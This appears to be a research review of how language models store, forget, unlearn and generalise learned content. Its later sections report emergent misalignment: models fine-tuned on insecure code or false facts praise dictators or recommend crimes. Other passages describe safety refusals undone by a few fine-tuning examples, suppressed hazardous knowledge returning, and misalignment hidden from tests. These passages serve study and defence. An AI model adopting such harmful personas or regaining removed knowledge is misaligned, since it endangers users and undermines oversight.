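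Greater variety can't fully explain the gains in models trained to think, because thinking made them give the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts. In Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, thinking produced at least one right answer more often but eight right answers less often. The researchers favour the retrieval explanation because the facts they tested require no reasoning and because thinking helped mainly with facts the model had encoded. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Thinking may help with reverse questions because a model can write down a candidate, such as Oasis, and then check it using the forward link.

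Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested how reasoning helps a model retrieve facts. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on the harder of two question sets, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to use the extra tokens for further computation, regardless of their content. With its normal reasoning, the model scored 27.9 and 56.9 per cent, so filler seems to account for most of the improvement when the model has only one attempt. Filler longer than about 2,000 tokens reduced accuracy on the harder set.

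The content of the reasoning mattered more when Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was right. They extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered correctly if given the first nine but named the seventh if given filler. The tenth king's name would have appeared in similar lists in the training data, so thinking may sometimes work by recreating a context like the original one.

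Models don't always make full use of reasoning to recall stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they did not need for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall.

Recalling related facts can also mislead a model if some of those facts are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On the harder set, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

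## How long traces last under further training and deliberate erasure

Training a network on new material can ruin what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since at least 1989. In a small example from Irie and colleagues, a network lost more than half of its accuracy on digits when it learned to recognise clothes. We can't tell from a fall in accuracy, any more than from a wrong answer, whether later training erased the trace or only made it harder to reach.

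### Forgetting that brief retraining reverses

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) began with a chat model that refused every harmful request in a test set. Fine-tuning on ten examples cut its safety score from 100 per cent to 0, and fine-tuning on ten refusals then raised it back to about 99. The recovery alone is weak evidence that the original safety training had survived, since ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

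Their experiment with invented people is more convincing. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and then on questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from almost 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues tested what remained by taking copies of the model from different points in training, retraining each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and testing it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 per cent, and a copy from the end of training scored 96 per cent. One invented person's birthday cannot be worked out from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the other half, and a model without the traces would have scored close to zero. At most about 4 per cent of the facts had therefore been lost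 by the end of training.

### Why old facts can disappear and return

Old facts sometimes come back without any retraining on old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details came from separate lists. Their hometowns, for example, came from different sets of cities. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined. When the new people's details came from both lists, recall of both groups declined steadily, without a collapse.

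The outer-product update helps explain the collapse. Questions about hometowns share most of their wording, so their input vectors overlap. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues write the vector for fact i as

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

All the facts share μ, while eᵢ is specific to one fact, and both have length 1. The specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two keys is about α. Each update for a new fact therefore adds about α times that fact's error signal to the layer's output for every old fact. If the new answers all come from one list, their error signals partly align, and the outputs for all the old facts shift in the same direction.

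Suppose the right answer to a question about someone in A scores 5, and the best answer from B's list scores 2. A shift that adds 4 to the score of every answer on B's list raises that wrong answer to 6, above the right one. The order of the answers on A's list has not changed, so removing the shift would restore the right answer.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each vector to a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, the part of the vector specific to each fact shrinks. At first this helps the model learn the new facts, because their specific parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so training reduces it, and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline.

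Palit and colleagues tested this account by subtracting the average change in scores from each old fact's scores. In their transformer, this removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, and removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

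In OLMo, further training brought the lost facts back when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never undoes it. They studied only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too.

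### Passages seen only once

The gains Chang and colleagues measured after single exposures faded quickly, which suggests that slow erosion would remove anything a model saw only once. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions in Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, whose developers had published the order of the training data. They chose passages that appeared once and that a compression program could not shorten much. They gave the model 32 tokens of each passage and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the original ones.

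The models never memorised most of these passages. For the rest, the number of edits needed rose and fell during training with no overall trend. Some passages needed more than 50 edits with one saved copy of the model but fewer than 10 with another saved within the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not seen them again in between.

To test whether the weights still held such a passage while the model was failing to produce it, Duan and colleagues added a little random noise to every weight, repeated this 200 times and kept the continuation closest to the original. This recovered the hidden passages, but not passages the model had seen and never reproduced, or passages that came later in the training data. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not recover the hidden passages. The model's loss was also much lower on the hidden passages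 than on the other two groups, so loss can reveal a weak trace that exact reproduction misses.

The model may have learned some of these passages from near-copies as well as from the single exposure. Published examples include an automatic message telling Spanish speakers in Ubuntu chat channels where to get help and a blog's disclaimer, and text like this has many near-copies online. Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis without passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example, but looser copies could remain, as Dentan and colleagues argue about other apparent memories of rare text. Unseen boilerplate of the same kind would be a better control than unseen passages in general.

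### A readable mark of training order

Training can also leave information about when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings so that the model couldn't identify them from pretraining. They split these aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about each group in turn, with five passes per group. Then they asked the model about the aliases in new wording and recorded its activations.

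The average activations for the six groups lay roughly along a line, in the order of training. A linear classifier could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was tested on aliases it had not been trained on, so it could not have memorised their groups.

The classifier scored 50 per cent when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, when it had received no fine-tuning, and when the researchers shuffled the group labels. To test whether the classifier was only detecting larger activations or greater confidence, Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched early and late aliases on six statistics of the activations and, separately, on seven statistics of the output scores. At most token positions, the matching lowered accuracy no more than discarding the same amount of data at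 random.

It is less clear what the mark measures. Retraining on an old group moved that group to the most recent end of the line, which suggests that the mark measures recency. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of five moved it in the same direction, so the amount of training matters too. The direction that separates familiar aliases from unfamiliar ones also puts the groups in order, so the mark may be a kind of familiarity that fades. It fades slowly. The classifier still scored about 63 per cent after 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, even though nothing in that training rewarded keeping the groups apart.

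These results qualify the contrast with human memory for events, because training can leave a model with enough information to judge which of two things came later. After fine-tuning on examples labelled with one of two training stages, the model named the right stage for 79.8 per cent of new aliases. It is unknown whether models ever use this information without such fine-tuning. The trace was much weaker for particular questions than for people, at about 60 per cent, and mixed training erased it completely.

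### Unlearning and tests of removal

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen content from a model, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Some methods make the content less probable while training the model normally on other text. Others scramble the activations that the content produces, or train the model on wrong answers. *K-Bench* (2026) also counts as unlearning methods that intervene while the model runs without changing its weights, though these can hide a trace but not remove it.

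To tell removal from failed recall, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test similar to the one Zheng and colleagues used for forgetting. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and ask about the remaining fifth. If the answers return, they must have been in the weights. The result is a recovery rate:

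recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

One study, using mainly Llama 3 8B, tested three unlearning methods on facts from pretraining. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three, as long as the methods had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. Because the questions were multiple choice, guessing alone would produce a rate above zero, but not one this high.

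Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect facts they knew were present. They trained invented birthdays into the lower half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the upper half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 per cent.

The birthdays were easier to remove when the model had learned them in ordinary fine-tuning, with a recovery rate below 35 per cent for two of the three methods. Success on benchmarks such as TOFU, which test the removal of fine-tuned facts, may therefore not carry over to what a model learned in pretraining.

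The test can expose hidden facts but cannot prove that facts are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of the facts might not uncover the others. Suppressed knowledge can also return without retraining when a developer stores the weights at lower precision, according to the research reviewed in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026).

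### Content that was never learned

Instead of erasing knowledge after training, developers can remove the text beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biological topics that could be misused. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test on these topics that did not show the answer options, and their general abilities did not suffer.

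On these initial tests, the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training did about as well as filtering, but they held up less well under further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier safeguards of this kind. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related text, which was more than ten times better than the suppression methods they tested. Even training on unrelated text quickly weakened the suppression, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Unrelated text could not have taught the missing facts, so the suppressed model must have kept them.

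Filtering affects only parametric memory. The filtered models could still use the answer when a passage in the prompt contained it. The filter also discarded some harmless documents on related subjects, so part of the models' resistance may come from knowing less about related biology.

### What would prove that a trace is gone

Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

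I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Checking this directly would require training many models on different versions of the fact, so researchers usually compare the unlearned model with a single model trained without it.

A model can retain traces of erased data even when its outputs nearly match those of a model never trained on that data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. The trace it kept may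 have been general features of Korean rather than particular sentences.

A network with new random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. This suggests that content can be removed by suppressing it and then training a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. Lee and colleagues also tried only partly randomising the old weights, which takes less computation. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The models in this comparison were small, with about 100 million weights in the language experiments.

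Fast relearning can also suggest a stored trace where there is none. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), classifiers retrained from scratch without one of ten classes scored 0 per cent on the missing class, but one relearning test raised this to between 12 and 54 per cent, depending on the class. None of that recovery can have come from a stored trace, so a relearning score means little unless it is compared with the score of a model that was never trained on the content.

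Unlearning methods introduced or tested in 2026 meet parts of this standard. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared edited models with a retrained one on TOFU using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. Methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour scored about 0.1, while methods that only lower the content's probability scored 0.7 to 1.2. This is clear progress on outputs, but Lee and colleagues' bilingual model would also have scored well. Membership inference could still detect the AI Engram method's edit. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining without the data.

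The strongest evidence of removal comes from systems that store a memory separately from the start. In *Engram Injection* (2026), Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues froze a 3-billion-weight model and stored TOFU's invented facts in separate, detachable units. Recall of the facts to be deleted was 0.01 before storage, 0.98 afterwards, and 0.01 again after their units were detached. Recall of the other facts stayed at 0.97. The model's original weights never changed, so they cannot hold a leftover copy of the deleted facts.

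Facts from ordinary pretraining have no such units, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to create something similar. During pretraining, text labelled as being on an unwanted topic updates only a designated set of weights, which the developer later deletes. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the data did. It also worked better when some articles were mislabelled, apparently because unlabelled text on the topic mostly updated the designated weights too. Any changes that text made to the other weights would survive the deletion.

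## How narrow training changes behaviour on unrelated subjects

A tendency learned in fine-tuning, such as apologising, can affect answers on subjects that were not in the training data. In 2025, researchers found that training on narrow data could also cause much broader and more harmful changes.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure answers. The code had flaws such as SQL injection vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run commands on a database, and no comments mentioned them. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A later version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

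In the standard test, a second model scores answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Rates from studies that used different questions or judge models are therefore hard to compare.

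As a control, Betley and colleagues used the same flawed code but changed the requests to say it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The reason the request implies for writing the code must also matter.

The effect also varies between models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, cite rates of about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 4.7 per cent for an open coding model with 32 billion weights. Nadaf cites a study by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in open models.

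### Harmless data with broad effects

Harmless training data can have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on archaic bird names could lead a model to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a strict way to judge this behaviour. When asked what year it is, for example, the model has to give a date in the 1800s, or something equivalent, as its own present. Avoiding the question doesn't count. The list of birds contains no instruction to behave this way, but the names are a clue to when the writer lived.

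Training a model on false answers can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In trivia, a mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the lowest level to over 60 per cent at the highest. The model's general abilities barely changed.

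The same team then changed one fact at a time, using 12 news events whose true outcome the model already preferred. For each event, they generated two sets of answers that asserted the same false outcome. They produced the first set by telling the model to state that outcome and never admit it was false, and the second by describing a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the model trained only on the questions and answers. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

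Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used a linear classifier on the activations to measure how much more strongly the models still represented the real outcome as true than the false one. With the first kind of data, this measure had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment, excluding one outlier. The models were most misaligned when they stated the false outcome but still represented the real one as true. Training can evidently change an answer without replacing the stored fact, and the mismatch may itself affect behaviour. The evidence that the mismatch affects behaviour is a correlation across about a dozen facts, and the two sets of answers also differed in wording.

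Narrow training can also have desirable broad effects. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that a model with no previous safety training was fine-tuned on two narrow safety categories, harassment and illegal acts, and became safer in others, including some that the researchers had filtered out of the data. A general habit of refusing could explain this result. But a model trained on narrow examples of consequentialist ethics agreed more with consequentialist than with deontological beliefs, which suggests that it had acquired a more specific outlook.

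### Three explanations

One explanation is that training data are evidence about their author. A model can predict text better if it represents what kind of person is writing, because people's habits carry over from one subject to another. If the fine-tuning data suggest a malicious author, training makes the model's representation of such an author more active, and its answers change on every subject. Researchers call this representation a persona, and the corresponding direction in activation space a persona direction. On this account, the security course prevents misalignment because it gives an innocent reason for the flawed code.

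Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that the model learns broad misalignment because it is easier for the optimiser to reach than narrow misalignment. A model that is harmful on all subjects fits the insecure-code data as well as one that is harmful only when writing code, but the narrow model also has to distinguish code from everything else, which may take a more complicated change to the weights. This explanation is compatible with the first, since an existing persona could make the broad solution easier to reach.

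In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep personas apart, so that it confuses the assistant with other characters instead of switching from one intact character to another.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If fine-tuning activates a stored persona, researchers should be able to find that persona before fine-tuning and produce misalignment by activating it directly. If the broad solution is a shortcut, how strongly training favours it should depend on the training method and how far that method allows a narrow solution. If personas are collapsing, the model should get worse at playing many kinds of characters.

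### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a response, and Nadaf ran that response back through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any differences in the model's activations on it had to come from the description of the speaker.

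Nadaf found the main directions of these differences separately for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. For each subject, they formed a subspace with four of the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model therefore represented recklessness in a similar way across the four subjects.

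To test whether misalignment depends on this shared subspace, Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the edited activation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The edit reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona to the original model, which had received no harmful training, increased misalignment from 0 to 45.4 per cent as the strength of the addition rose. Adding a random vector of equal length had no such effect.

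These results are good evidence that the model could already express a harmful persona and that fine-tuning used it. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice in its training data. Its score for learning that advice fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf could not tell whether narrow and broad misalignment depend on the same persona or whether the edit prevented the model from representing bad characters at all.

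The evidence that training responds to the author's apparent intent is weaker. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned. With the educational version, the figure was 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so the original control did not work here. The first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more with the insecure code than with the educational version, but a first step on ordinary chat data pushed it more than either.

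### Expression and storage

Nadaf also tried filtering the persona directions out of the weight gradient, so that matrices writing to the residual stream could not learn to write in those directions. This barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6 per cent with the filter and 26.7 per cent without it. The comparison with the activation experiment is imperfect because this experiment trained only two kinds of matrix instead of seven.

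A weight change can alter the inputs to later layers, and the existing weights in those layers may then activate the persona. Training therefore does not have to make any matrix produce the persona directly.

Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition either. Only 0.3 per cent of the weight change lay along the persona directions, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. As in the studies of factual recall, finding where information appears in the activations did not show which weight changes had stored it.

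### Villains in the pretraining text

If the persona exists before fine-tuning, it probably comes from earlier training. Drake and Eberstadt detected a misalignment direction in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates what kind of text might produce such directions in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights.

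Researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and the other on good advice about the same subject. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the harmful copy. These included features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Features for refusal and for the assistant's identity were less active.

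The researchers tested 126 of these features by steering the models trained on good advice, adding a multiple of each feature's vector to the activations. About a fifth of the features caused coherent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35 per cent misaligned. Features picked at random from the same group, those that fine-tuning had changed most, almost never had this effect.

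Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features. Fictional villains, domination and coercive control came up repeatedly, often in blogs and on fan pages about characters. The features for sarcasm responded to mocking text on many subjects. This suggests where the personas came from but does not show that these documents created them. The developers have not published the models' pretraining data, so the researchers had to search a different collection. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to form it.

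Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not cause clear misalignment. Even after the researchers turned the documents into answers to questions, at most 4.6 per cent of the models' responses were misaligned, and about a third of the responses in that case were incoherent. A language model then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training on these made up to 10.4 per cent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with less than 10 per cent incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0 per cent misaligned answers in the same setting. Both the villainous content and the way it was presented therefore affected the results. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples work by connecting an existing persona to the assistant's role.

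Known persona directions can't predict every effect of fine-tuning. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked their two kinds of false-fact data against directions for eight traits, including dishonesty and manipulativeness. Both kinds scored higher than true data on several traits, but their scores were similar even though one kind caused more misalignment than the other. The scores seem to have reflected that the data were false, but not how training on the data would affect the model.

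### When the broad solution is easier

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the training method affects how widely misalignment spreads. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, 3.4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights on the same data.

A higher-rank LoRA correction has more room for a specialised solution. In a separate comparison, misalignment fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt infer that a small correction lacks the room to learn insecure coding separately, as a larger one can, so it relies on the existing persona. This fits the idea that broad misalignment is a shortcut.

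But capacity isn't the only factor. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed low at every rank. And when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of answers were misaligned. They suggest that the result also depends on how far the training data are from the persona. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, whereas insecure code looks much like other code.

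### Why removing a direction can fail

Some attempts to suppress a persona have worked, while others have had no effect or made misalignment worse:

| Intervention | When | Misaligned answers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations | During fine-tuning | 27.7% to 0.0% | Nadaf |
| Remove it from the weight gradient | During fine-tuning | 26.7% to 26.6% | Nadaf |
| Remove it from activations | After fine-tuning | About a third fewer | Nadaf |
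| Remove one persona direction from activations | After fine-tuning | 21% to 10% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Steer away from the direction | During fine-tuning | About 24% to 50% | Drake and Eberstadt |

Steering a model away from a persona during training can leave the persona stronger, because the weights may learn to compensate. Suppose the training data favour a persona strength of 2, and steering subtracts 3 at every step. The weights then have to produce a strength of 5 to fit the data, and if the steering stops after training, the full 5 remains. Removing the persona's direction instead sets its strength to zero whatever the weights produce, so producing more of it would not improve the fit.

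By the same reasoning, steering towards a harmful persona during training should reduce what the weights have to learn. Drake and Eberstadt report that Chen and colleagues (2025) prevented models from acquiring unwanted traits this way. The arithmetic greatly simplifies a network with many layers, but it explains why two operations that both sound like suppression can have opposite effects.

Training may also produce the same behaviour in another way. Nadaf cites two methods that penalised persona-related activity instead of removing it completely. In one, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions, and in the other, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Other ways of producing the behaviour could also explain why removing a direction after fine-tuning eliminates only some of the misalignment. A persona direction can therefore affect behaviour without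 being its only cause.

### Do the personas become less distinct?

To test for persona collapse, Costa and Vicente gave language models a questionnaire about moral values and asked them to answer as 100 different characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. The models answered each of 30 questions ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers compared four models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on insecure code and after fine-tuning on secure code.

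Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o's answers more extreme and less consistent. Before fine-tuning, 19 per cent of its ratings were 0 or 5, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. When asked the same question repeatedly, the model trained on insecure code gave ratings at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question. This happened for two combinations after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning.

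General loss of ability is an unlikely cause. None of the models had a statistically detectable fall in accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. The insecure GPT-4o also made no mistakes on 300 simple lookup questions that required the same answer format.

A switch to an evil character doesn't fully explain the results either. The original models gave low ratings for care and fairness when Costa and Vicente told them to play toxic characters, but the insecure models' ratings stayed high. In one Qwen model, the activations for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer directions after insecure training. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would have left that variation unchanged.

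The evidence that collapse is specific to harmful training is weaker. A measure of consistency fell on average by 75 per cent after insecure training, but also by 60 per cent after secure training. The loss of variation was clear only in the last layers of the Qwen model. Averaged over all 94 layers, insecure and secure training differed by only about half a percentage point. Nobody has yet shown that preventing the collapse would prevent misalignment, and the collapse could be a side effect of the same training that strengthens a harmful persona.

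### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

If a disposition affects unrelated answers, some sign of it may appear in the activations for unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, a method of looking for such signs.

They run 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and record the activations at the first five tokens in the middle layer. For each position j, they calculate

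δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Averaging over so many texts cancels most of what is specific to each one, leaving a constant change that fine-tuning has made to the model's activations regardless of the text.

To interpret δⱼ, the researchers insert a scaled copy of it into the model's activations on a short prompt in which the model has been repeating tokens, then check which tokens it predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding δⱼ to its activations as it writes. When they asked the steered financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

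The researchers tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven original ones. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six played a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, an example of subliminal learning. At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject.

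Minder and colleagues then gave these activation results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models when it could question them five times, and for 82 per cent when it could not question them at all. An agent that could only chat with the models managed this for 39 per cent, even with 50 chances to question them.

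### Why the trace is so easy to read

The signal seems to be a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, a model can predict the documents better by activating cake-related concepts all the time. The data includes no documents on other subjects, so training doesn't penalise the model for activating those concepts there too. The shared shift that made old facts temporarily disappear in the experiments by Palit and colleagues probably has a similar cause, since the new facts also had something in common.

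Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three models trained on false facts. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δⱼ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the constant change had been helping with those documents. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the change was overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but it also became worse after similar replacements along unrelated directions.

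Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the signal substantially, even at one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal numbers of each, the investigating agent could no longer reliably identify the training subject. But the extra text also made the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well, so the signal may have weakened partly because the models had learned less.

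Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Hidden training may therefore be harder to detect in a commercial chatbot than results from narrowly fine-tuned models suggest. The persona signals in Nadaf's models may also be unusually strong, because those models were trained on the same kinds of bad advice as the misaligned models in this study.

A model can also remain misaligned even when tests detect less misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which diluting the harmful training data hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled that data.

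## Odd preferences and habits whose origin is hidden

Some of a model's habits have no visible source in its training, unlike the harmful answers a model gives after training on bad medical advice. A chatbot may keep mentioning goblins, or a model trained only on lists of numbers may start to favour owls. Researchers have traced a few of these habits to a particular part of training. For others, they know the source but disagree about how the habit got into the weights, and some habits have no accepted explanation.

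### Goblins in ChatGPT

The most fully traced case in a commercial product comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in harmless metaphors. The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from the optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response without that personality.

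Part of the explanation is the Nerdy personality's system prompt (instructions placed in the context before the user's message), which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. But OpenAI had also trained the model for this personality with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers in the right style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets its researchers audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same task.

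OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread to responses without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate tripled from 1 to 3 per cent with the prompt, it might triple from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent without it. Some spread like this is expected, because the same weights produce both kinds of response and similar inputs interfere with each other.

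OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a habit that the reward has strengthened gets into the next set of training data. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The evidence from interventions is incomplete. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often, but removing a prompt does not test what the reward did to the weights. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions. OpenAI has since removed the reward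 and filtered creature words out of its training data. It has not published results from a model trained without the reward but otherwise the same way, which would show whether the reward was necessary.

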